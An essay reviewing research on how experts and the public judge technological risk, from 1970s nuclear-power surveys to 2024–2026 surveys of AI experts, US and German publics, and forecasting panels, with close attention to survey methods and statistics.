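# How Experts and the Public Judge the Risk of Advanced AI

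## What studies of earlier technologies found about experts and the public

Psychologists have surveyed experts and lay people about the dangers of technologies since the late 1970s. For nuclear power, the best-known case, they usually found that experts saw less risk than the public did. This may not hold for advanced AI, because many people who publish AI research put the probability of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at several percent or more. It is therefore unclear which group is more worried about AI, and whether the old explanation for the gap applies. Researchers can use the methods of the older surveys to test whether the pattern holds.

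### What a survey of risk measures

Perceived risk is how risky a person judges something to be. Surveys record it as a rating, a stated level of concern or a probability, and answers in one form can't be converted into another.

A rating places a hazard on a numerical scale, often relative to other hazards. Someone who rates vaccinations 10 and handguns 200 judges handguns to be twenty times as risky, but has not estimated how many people either will kill. A level of concern is a phrase from a short list, such as "somewhat" or "very" concerned, and pollsters report the share of people who chose it. A probability is a claim about a defined event in a defined period, so later events can count for or against it. Someone who gives a disaster a 1% chance may worry about it more than someone who gives it 5%, so questions about concern and probability can rank the same people differently.

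The way researchers summarise a group's answers matters just as much. Suppose five experts put the probability of some disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 50%. Their median (the middle answer) is 2%, but their mean (the ordinary average) is 11.6%, mostly because of the single answer of 50%. If five members of the public all answer 5%, their median and mean are both 5%. The public then sees more than twice the risk that the experts see if researchers compare medians, but less than half if they compare means. Some researchers use a geometric mean (here, the fifth root of the five answers multiplied together), which reduces the effect of extreme answers and gives the experts 2.2%.

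The form of the question can move the answers further than any real difference between groups. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described an experiment on how deadly people think various illnesses are. When the experimenters asked for the number of deaths per 100,000 cases of influenza, the average answer was 393. When they told other people that 80 million catch influenza in a normal year and asked how many die, the average answer was 4,800, which works out at 6 per 100,000. The two questions ask for the same quantity, and the answers differ by a factor of more than 60. (The recorded rate was 1 per 100,000.)

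The period over which a risk is measured also matters. A fatal crash happens about once in every 3.5 million car trips, but over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, the chance of dying in a crash is about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure viewed seat belts more favorably than people who considered the figure for a single trip.

### *Rating the Risks*

The expectation that experts worry less than the public comes largely from psychometric studies, in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups of Americans to rate 30 activities and technologies. Three were lay groups, made up of 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students, and 25 business and professional people from the Active Club. The fourth was made up of 15 people chosen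 for their professional work in risk assessment, including a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist. "Expert" here therefore meant someone who assessed risks for a living, not someone who designed reactors.

Participants first thought about the ways each item could kill people, including, for motor vehicles, collisions with cyclists and pedestrians. They then ranked the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky one a 10, and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item. The researchers urged them to cross-check their scores until they believed them.

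All three lay groups thought motorcycles, other motor vehicles and handguns were highly risky, and vaccinations, home appliances, power mowers and football were fairly safe. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, compared with twenty-second for the League members. The experts also saw more risk than the lay groups did in surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power, and much less in police work and mountain climbing.

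The study found that experts and lay people ranked hazards in a different order, and that experts ranked one radiation technology higher than lay people did and another lower. It does not show that lay people fear technology more than experts do. Ranks are relative, so a group that moves one hazard down its list has to move another up. The risk ratings can't be compared across people either, because each participant's scale started from the item that person considered least risky, so an expert's 100 and a student's 200 have no common unit.

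To find out why the orders differed, the researchers compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings and deaths rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 that they had no such relation. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these figures suggests that death counts account statistically for roughly 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% of the variation in the lay ratings. *Rating the Risks* concluded that the experts treated "risk" as more or less another word for annual deaths.

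Lay people got many death counts wrong, but those errors cannot explain why the League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. In the related studies that Slovic and colleagues reviewed in 1980, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They judged homicide to be about as frequent a cause of death as stroke, when stroke killed about eleven times as many people. But the lay groups' estimates of deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year were low, so the League members and the students must have based their ranking on more than those deaths.

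The researchers therefore asked how many times more deaths a disastrous year would bring than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year for 100 reactors. At those odds, such an accident adds an average of fewer than two deaths per thousand years. It therefore has almost no effect on estimates of average annual deaths, but it still matters to someone who cares how bad a bad year could be.

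The four groups also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they understand it and how much they dread it. Experts and lay people gave similar average ratings. All four groups placed nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale, rating it involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded, with delayed effects. X-rays, which also involve radiation, were rated more voluntary, more familiar and less dreaded. For the League members and students, ratings of dread and lethality, together with their estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly (a multiple correlation of 0.95). The experts' risk ratings were not related to any of the nine qualities.

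Experts and the public roughly agreed about what nuclear power was like. Their central disagreement in the older literature was over whether dread and the potential for disaster should count in a judgment of "risk" at all. That is partly a question about values, which is one reason Slovic and colleagues opposed leaving decisions about hazards to experts alone.

These studies don't establish whether experts or the public were right about reactors. The figure for annual deaths from nuclear power was an estimate, based on what the researchers called uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. That estimate came from much the same kind of analysis as the experts' opinion, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence of the experts' accuracy than it looks. The committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1978 was certain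 that the study had understated its margins of error, though it could not say by how much.

Slovic and colleagues gathered other cases of overconfident experts. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. In another experiment, professional car mechanics saw a diagram of the reasons a car will not start, with several branches removed. They should have assigned about 44% of failures to "other problems" to account for the missing branches, but they assigned about 22%, not much better than lay people.

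Lay judgments were distorted too, because people tend to judge an event as frequent when they can easily recall or imagine examples of it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. For two US newspapers, the number of deaths the paper reported from a given cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number people believed it killed, and the correlation was stronger when the researchers held true death rates constant. The influence may run both ways, since editors also print what readers care about. But the public may well overestimate a hazard that gets heavy, vivid coverage, as nuclear power did. The 1980 paper argued that vivid images can increase public fear, and that their absence can keep experts from seeing ways a system might fail.

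### How well the pattern stands up

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. They faulted the methods of the early studies and argued that social and demographic factors confounded the results of the later ones.

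Demographic differences can confound comparisons between experts and the public. In many surveys, men and people with more education and income give lower risk ratings. If an expert panel consists mostly of well-paid men with doctorates and the lay sample resembles the general population, the experts may give lower ratings even if their expertise has no effect. Only a comparison that matches the groups or adjusts for these differences can separate the effect of expertise from that of demographics.

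The complaint about methods applies to *Rating the Risks*. It had only fifteen experts, and the researchers picked them, so no one can say what wider population of experts they represented. The lay groups were convenience samples, chosen because they were easy to reach. Another problem seems to me at least as serious. People whose job is to compare hazards by expected deaths will probably rate them that way, so the 0.92 correlation may describe the habits of risk assessors more than what people come to believe once they know a technology well.

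There is even less evidence on whether experts judge risks more accurately than the public. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) noted in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* that only one earlier study had tested this, the Slovic group's study with its mixed group of 15 experts. That study measured accuracy against annual deaths, which the experts had apparently been estimating and the lay groups had not. Wright and his colleagues ran a new test with insurance underwriters as the experts and university students as the lay group. According to their abstract, both groups did quite well at ranking lethal events by likelihood, which led the researchers to doubt the common-sense assumption that professional risk assessors are better at judging the size of a risk.

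Rowe and Wright found only weak evidence that experts and the public judge risk differently, which does not show that the groups agree. The rankings in the 1979 study also give some reason to doubt that demographics explain the difference. A group that simply rated every risk lower would still rank the risks in the same order as everyone else. For demographics to account for the results, being male or well educated would have to push nuclear power down the list and X-rays up it, which is possible but needs more argument. Social background clearly had some effect, since the Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places lower than the League members did, but the experts ranked it twelve places lower than the Active Club did.

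Later work on radiation reached similar conclusions. Slovic (2012), in *The perception gap*, wrote that surveys in the United States and elsewhere had consistently found that the public rated nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays and radon gas as much lower ones, while most radiation experts saw less danger than the public in nuclear power and waste and more in X-rays and radon. He added that the difference is not simply a matter of how much people know, and he gave weight to trust in those who run a technology and to its direct personal benefits, such as the diagnosis a patient gets from an X-ray, which have little equivalent for someone living near a waste store.

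Experts and the public do seem to judge the risk of radiation differently, with experts more worried about some sources. There is much weaker evidence that experts generally see less risk in technology than the public does.

### Technologies where the experts worried more

In the 1970s, leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, publicly warned of a remote chance that newly made organisms could contaminate the world outside the laboratory. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quoted, people first praised the scientists' sense of responsibility. Then the debate heated up, the scarier scenarios got wider publicity, and the scientists who had started the debate came under attack. Many regretted having spoken. The account included no survey of both groups, and its writer clearly sided with the scientists. Still, it suggests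 that the gap between experts and the public can reverse within a few years, with experts worried first and the public later becoming more worried than they are.

The best-measured exception is nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) put identically worded questions to 1,015 US adults by telephone and 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. Their expert sample was far better than the 1979 one. They started with more than 90,000 publications and wrote to the roughly 1,000 US scientists whose work in the field had been cited at least five times.

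Scientists were more hopeful than the public about the benefits of nanotechnology, such as new medical treatments and a cleaner environment. Of the seven possible drawbacks in the survey, the public was more concerned about five: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. Scientists were more concerned about pollution and new health problems. Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), a blog report on the study, said that more than 30% of scientists were concerned about health problems, compared with 20% of the public. The margins of error were about 5 and 3 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

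Scheufele and his co-authors wrote that the historical pattern "may be reversed for nanotechnology". This overstates their findings, because the pattern reversed for only two of the seven drawbacks listed, and those were the two most ordinary. The pattern held for the most exotic drawback, "nanobots". NSF, the US government's science-funding agency, reported that about one in ten members of the public saw a risk from them, compared with one in twenty researchers.

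The scientists' extra worry could be an artefact of who answered the survey. About 40% of the scientists and about 31% of the public replied, so both samples could have non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. But if scientists are more often men with advanced degrees, and such people usually give lower risk ratings, the comparison should have understated how worried the scientists were relative to similar lay people.

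Scheufele and colleagues attributed the exception to where the discussion had taken place. Scientists and officials had been arguing for some time about how little research existed on the safety of nanomaterials. The UK's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering had asked for more research, and US regulators had held hearings. An environmental group had petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency over products containing silver nanoparticles, and Amazon had removed mentions of nanotechnology from its descriptions of such products. Hardly any of this reached the public, whose news about nanotechnology was mostly favourable. In the blog report, Scheufele said the scientists were pointing out that nobody had done the research, not announcing problems.

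That account fits the availability heuristic fairly well. Coverage of nuclear reactors was frequent and frightening, and the public feared them more than experts did. Nanomaterials got sparse, positive coverage, and the public was less concerned about them than experts were. If that is right, whether the public worries more or less than experts depends on what the public has heard as well as on what experts know, and the difference may reverse when the coverage changes.

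By contrast, a Swiss study from earlier in 2007, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), reported that the public was more concerned about nanotechnology than experts and industry were. It compared 375 lay people with a convenience sample of 46 experts, so it has the weaknesses that Rowe and Wright criticized, and the US study deserves more weight on the specific hazards that study covered.

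Experts also disagree with each other, partly according to where they work. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) reports a survey of members of the Society of Toxicology and the lay public about chemical risks. Toxicologists differed greatly from lay people, but toxicologists in industry, academia and government also differed from each other, and those in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign. The profession was sharply split over the basic question of whether animal tests can predict what a chemical will do to people. The measured gap between experts and the public therefore depends on which experts are surveyed. A sample heavy with industry scientists would have produced a wider gap than a sample of academics.

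### What would count as a reversal for AI

The clearest reversal would be experts giving a higher answer than the public when researchers ask both groups the same question about the same event over the same period. Comparing AI researchers' probability of extinction with the share of the public who say they are concerned about AI does not meet that standard, because the two numbers measure different things. If the experts' mean is higher than the public's but their median is lower, as in the example of the five experts above, then a minority of experts is very worried, but this is not a reversal between the groups.

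Scheufele and his co-authors found that scientists worried more than the public about pollution and health problems from nanotechnology, but less about self-replicating robots. This is a reason to compare expert and public views of AI one hazard at a time. The risk of AI can mean lost jobs, surveillance, weapons or human extinction, and experts may well be more worried than the public about one and less worried about another. It would be more surprising to find experts more worried than the public about an AI catastrophe, because the nanotechnology scientists were less worried about self-replicating robots.

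A finding that experts rate the risk of AI higher than the public does would also need to hold across different groups of experts. The 15 risk assessors of 1979, the highly cited nanotechnology scientists and the industry toxicologists had quite different relationships to the technologies they judged. For AI, the finding would carry less weight if it appeared only among researchers who specialise in its dangers than if it also appeared among other AI researchers and employees of the companies that build AI. Judging by the industry toxicologists, those employees' interests should lower their risk ratings.

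The experts of 1979 ranked nuclear power low because they estimated that it killed few people in a year. Human extinction has no annual death count, so an AI researcher who puts a probability on it is judging disaster potential, which the League members weighed and the 1979 experts left out. If AI experts turn out to be more worried than the public, they will resemble the lay people of 1979 in what they count as risk. If they turn out to be less worried, annual deaths cannot explain the difference.

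## The view that the public sees more risk in AI than experts do

People who work on AI are on average more hopeful about it than the public, and less worried about most of the harms that surveys ask about. Four research teams reported this between 2024 and 2026, using data from the United States, Germany and a mostly European group of internet users. They reached the same result even though they defined experts differently and asked different questions. All four findings fit the expectation that AI will repeat the history of nuclear power, which the public feared more than experts did.

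### General outlook and everyday harms

The best samples come from the Pew Research Center. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys from 2024. In August, Pew questioned 5,410 US adults from a standing panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. It then weighted their answers so that the sample matched the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other traits.

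No register of AI experts exists, so Pew made its own list from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. It looked for the email addresses of those living in the United States and surveyed 1,013 of them between August and October 2024. Respondents had to confirm that they lived in the country and did work or research related to AI. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy, social science or ethics, so Pew's "experts" include people who study AI's effects on society and may never have trained a model.

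| Question | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
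| Extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public differ most in their general outlook on AI. Their levels of concern about inaccurate information and bias are equal or nearly equal. Similar shares (56% of experts and about six in ten adults) also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A slight majority of experts were at least as concerned as they were excited, including 38% who said they were equally excited and concerned, compared with 89% of the public.

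On jobs, Pew's experts most resemble the nuclear experts of the 1970s in worrying less than the public, but not because they think AI is less capable. Pew found that 62% of experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Half the experts (51%) thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, as did 19% of the public. An expert who believes AI works well can therefore expect more disruption in a given trade than a lay person does, while worrying less about jobs overall.

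Both samples have a non-response problem. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, 91% of the panel members it approached for this survey answered, but the rate falls to 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. People did not join that panel to talk about AI, which makes a large bias on this subject less likely. The expert answers are less reliable, because Pew had no population figures to weight them against and warned that they represent only the experts who replied. Either enthusiastic or worried experts may have been more likely to answer. Only a very lopsided response would produce a gap of 39 points in general outlook, but a gap of five or ten points on a single concern is less reliable.

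A smaller and more recent survey found the same ordering, but both groups were much more pessimistic. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 practitioners (academics and industry staff who work on AI) and 212 members of the public for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), focusing mostly on language technologies such as chatbots. Among the public, 83% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Over the longer term, such as the next ten years, 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected a negative effect.

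Both of their groups were more pessimistic than Pew's, with only 33% of the practitioners and 10% of the public taking a favourable view of the long term, compared with Pew's 56% and 17%. Recruitment may explain some of the difference. Loakman and Lin used university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and asked people to pass the questionnaire on, so it is unclear what population either group represents. With 76 practitioners, the rise from 46% to 51% amounts to about four people. Still, if half of those who build a technology expect it to do net harm, they are not much like the reassuring experts of the nuclear debate, even when the public is more negative still.

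About 30% of the public respondents in that survey worked in technology, outside AI. Loakman and Lin found no statistically significant difference between them and the rest of the public, so general technical literacy did not obviously lead people to share the practitioners' optimism. The subgroup had around 60 people, though, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

### Gender and employer

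Rowe and Wright objected that social and demographic differences could be mistaken for differences in expertise in the older literature. Pew reported men's and women's answers separately, which allows a partial check. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public.

Those shares yield 56% overall only if roughly three-quarters of the experts who answered were men. If half had been women, the expert figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Gender therefore accounts for a small part of the gap. Women experts were also more positive than men in the general public (36% against 22%), and a smaller share of them were more concerned than excited (24% against 46%).

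The check does not cover education or income. More education seems to make people calmer about older hazards, but it may not do so for AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education, and people who knew more about ChatGPT, saw greater risks in AI.

The gap between male and female experts also depends on the harm. In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report, women experts were far more worried than their male colleagues about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, and roughly as worried about impersonation and lost jobs. A panel with more women would therefore have been more worried than the public about bias and inaccurate information, on which experts and the public were nearly level.

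Experts' views differed most by employer when Pew asked about companies. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the gap did not reflect a general difference in trust. Neil and colleagues found a similar split between toxicologists in industry and those elsewhere.

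The split between company and university experts could come from self-interest or from first-hand knowledge of how companies handle AI, and the survey can't separate the two. The public's answers are harder to fit with the older pattern, in which the public sees more risk than experts do. Among the public, 59% also lacked confidence in companies, nearly the same share as among the academics, so on that question company staff differed from both groups.

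### What people expect to gain

In the older research, people tended to judge a technology less risky when they found it more useful, as with medical X-rays. AI experts expect AI to bring great benefits. Three-quarters of Pew's experts thought AI was more likely to help than harm them personally, while only a quarter of the public did and a third were unsure. Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University measured how much expecting benefits matters.

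The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do or be within ten years, from "promotes innovation" to "destroys humanity", and gave each participant 15 of them at random. The public sample was 1,100 people, chosen to resemble the German population in age, gender, social status and region. The team recruited 119 academic experts, most of whom worked in Germany, through its own contacts and by emailing people who had published in the field. Participants answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to scores from −100 to 100, with 0 as neutral.

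The analysis used participants' ratings of how likely each statement was to come true, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative it would be overall. On average, experts rated the statements as more likely (25 against 13 for the public), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Their overall rating was −4, close to neutral, compared with −20 for the public.

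To see how people trade risk against benefit, the researchers ran a regression for each group. A regression estimates how far one rating moves, on average, when another moves by a point and the rest stay put. The results come to:

- Experts: overall value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: overall value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

A point of risk counts about half as much as a point of benefit for the public (0.361 versus 0.703) and a little under a third as much for experts.

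If news of some failure raised everyone's risk rating for the statement that AI "decides on medical treatments" by 30 points, these formulas imply that the public's overall rating would drop by about 11 points, nearly twice the experts' drop of about 6. To offset this, the benefit rating would have to rise by 15 points among the public and 9 among experts. These figures are rough for any single statement, because the researchers fitted the formulas to people's average ratings across all 15 statements.

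The public's dislike of AI seems to come from how it rates risk and benefit, not from weighing risk more heavily than experts do. On medical treatments, the experts rated risk at 13 and benefit at 55, while the public rated risk at 46 and benefit at 6. Applying the public's formula to the experts' ratings gives an overall judgment of about +30, while applying the experts' formula to the public's ratings gives about −15, almost exactly the public's actual judgment.

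The same swap works on the averages for all 71 statements. Putting the public's ratings through the experts' formula gives −20, which is the public's actual verdict. So the two groups' overall verdicts differ almost entirely because they see different risks and benefits, rather than because they weigh them differently. The difference in rated benefit matters more, accounting for 13 or 14 points of overall value on either formula, compared with 3 to 6 for the difference in rated risk.

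Experts were also more willing to call something both useful and dangerous. The correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Members of the public who saw much risk in AI mostly saw little use in it, whereas experts' risk ratings predicted their benefit ratings less well. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people like their judgments of a technology to be consistent. They may be right, but a correlation can't show whether seeing benefits makes people play down risks or seeing risks makes them play down benefits.

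In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public favoured letting companies train AI on publicly available material without explicit consent. Loakman and Lin noted that many AI jobs pay much better than most of the public's, and that easier access to data could speed up practitioners' careers while other people's jobs come under threat. If so, the experts' higher benefit ratings may be accurate for themselves but offer little evidence of how everyone else will fare.

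The German study's expert sample is a weak point, because 62 of its 119 experts described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, one or two steps below "expert". Whether a person was in the expert or the public group explained only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings taken together. The differences between the groups are statistically significant, but a randomly chosen expert and a randomly chosen member of the public could easily differ in the opposite direction from their groups.

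### How likely and how bad

People's overall opinion of AI mixes hopes with fears, so to learn what they think about the risk alone, researchers have to ask how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked both questions about 18 risks from AI much more capable than today's. The risks included monopolies, discrimination, lost privacy, terrorist attacks, war between the United States and China, and human extinction. For each one, participants used one slider to rate the chance that it would happen "in the next decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and another to rate its impact, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

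US registered voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. The gap was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood (regression coefficients of 0.65 and 0.31). Voters differed most from experts on misuse, such as terrorists building weapons with AI, which they rated as more likely and more harmful, relative to the other risks, than experts did. They also gave higher likelihoods to the three "existential" risks: an AI-run dystopia, the collapse of civilisation, and extinction. Voters were also more in favour of slowing AI development.

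The two groups nevertheless ranked the classes of risk in much the same order. Both thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging if they occurred. In 1979, by contrast, experts and lay people ranked risks in different orders.

The expert sample is also the weak part of this study. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years, and 120 (1.5%) took part. They acknowledged that especially concerned or especially unconcerned experts might have been more likely to answer. The $50 gift card for ten minutes' work reduces this problem a little, because it gave people a reason to reply that was unrelated to their opinions. The 396 voters were recruited from an online platform, and after heavy weighting their answers provided about as much statistical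 information as those of 140 people chosen at random. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called it indeterminate whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist.

Brauner and colleagues' statements include a few of the same extreme kind, and the gaps there are wide. On the −100 to 100 scale, the average ratings were:

| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Risky: experts | Risky: public |
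|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| independently writes news | 81 | 56 | 70 | 50 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

The experts flatly rejected the idea that AI will destroy humanity within ten years, while the public only doubted it. The public also leaned towards thinking that AI will escape human control, but the experts leaned against it. These figures are the strongest support in the literature for the view that the nuclear pattern extends to the worst outcomes.

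The risk ratings are harder to interpret. Both groups rated the destruction of humanity as a smaller personal risk than an AI that knows everything about them, which makes no sense if "risk" means only how bad the consequences would be. People were probably also considering how likely each scenario was, or reporting how much it bothered them.

In the lower rows, contrary to the older pattern, the experts saw more risk than the public did in AI that favours certain groups, writes the news or collects personal information. Each statement got only about 25 expert ratings, so a ten-point difference on one of them means little, but the gaps on news and favouritism are at least twice that size. These topics overlap with those on which Pew's experts were as worried as the public, or slightly more.

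### How much of this concerns catastrophe

Very little of this evidence is about AI killing large numbers of people. The specific concerns McClain and colleagues reported include lost jobs, impersonation, misused data and weaker human connection. Loakman and Lin asked whether AI's effect on society was good or bad. Only one of Brauner and colleagues' 71 statements describes the end of humanity, and participants rated its likelihood on a six-step scale that can't be converted into a probability.

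A question about AI's overall effect can fail to measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. A researcher who sees a 90% chance of large benefits and a 10% chance of human extinction might sincerely answer that AI's effect on the country over 20 years will be "somewhat positive". A neighbour who expects duller work, worse news and no chance of extinction might answer "somewhat negative". Pew would count the researcher among the optimists. Its finding of 56% for experts against 17% for the public is therefore compatible with experts putting either a higher or a lower probability on catastrophe than the public does.

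That leaves Gruetzemacher and colleagues' existential items, which did ask for percentages and drew higher answers from the voters. Their slider started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point, so a participant who thought extinction had a 0.1% chance had to answer either 0% or 1%. The time limit also matters, because a researcher who expects dangerous AI around 2050 should give low numbers for the next decade or two, and even lower ones for Brauner and colleagues' ten years, while still thinking the danger over a century is considerable.

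The claim that the public sees more risk than experts do is therefore well supported for jobs, human connection and attitudes to AI in general, but poorly supported for bias and misinformation. For catastrophe, the evidence comes from about 120 experts out of 8,000 and a couple of dozen ratings of one sentence. A better test would ask larger groups of experts and members of the public the same percentage question over a longer period, as the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

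## The view that experts rate AI catastrophe as more likely than the public does

Experts rate at least one kind of AI disaster as much more likely than the public does. In the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause serious harm by 2050, and the experts' median answer was nearly twice the public's. AI researchers also give probabilities of several percent or more to far worse outcomes, including human extinction, but the public's answers to those questions are harder to compare.

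### A serious harm by 2050

LEAP's experts are a broader group than the AI researchers in most other surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 people from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month, though not all of them answer every time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 came from industry. More than half were economists or policy researchers, who may follow AI closely without having built it. That wave also had 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

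The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of a survey. Participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

The superforecasters' answer is further evidence that the public's figure is too low. Experts might overestimate what AI will do because they have built careers on it, but most superforecasters have not, and they gave an even higher probability than experts did.

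Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Fifty deaths is about the toll of one bad train crash, so someone could answer 90% without believing that AI threatens civilisation. The question mostly measures whether people expect AI to run enough important machinery by 2050 for something to go badly wrong.

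Experts and superforecasters both estimated that such an event, if it ever happens, has a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate answers.

Another panel of experts gave much higher probabilities for the near term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgments, see how the group answered, and then answer again. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post announcing the results, the 272 experts gave each of 18 risks, out of 24, more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or other harms. Five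 of the risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure, but they are still hard to reconcile with LEAP's 16% or so by 2031. The phrase "other harms" may explain some of the difference, and the length of the list probably explains some too. The car mechanics in the older research gave too little weight to causes missing from their diagram, and a list of 24 risks leaves few causes missing. Since experts' numbers vary this much between studies, only a study that asks experts and the public the same thing can measure the gap between them.

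### Why the public's estimate is lower

The public probably gave a lower answer partly because it expects less progress in AI. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reported that LEAP's public participants expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of forecasts. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

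The eighth wave, a month before the one on catastrophe, showed the same pattern. It included a question about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by the time a human expert would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. People who expect AI to be weaker and to do less of the world's work have reason to expect fewer accidents from it.

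This is an inference from separate questions, but it fits Brauner and colleagues' results in Germany. The experts they surveyed rated the average statement about AI's future as more likely to come true than the public did, but were much more doubtful that AI would destroy humanity. Someone who expects AI to do more things can easily expect it to cause more accidents too, and still find the end of the world far-fetched.

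Experts can be both more hopeful about AI than the public and more likely to predict a disaster, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy can reasonably expect large benefits along with a few deadly failures. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Superforecasters, the most optimistic group on that question, also gave the highest probability of a serious harm a few weeks later.

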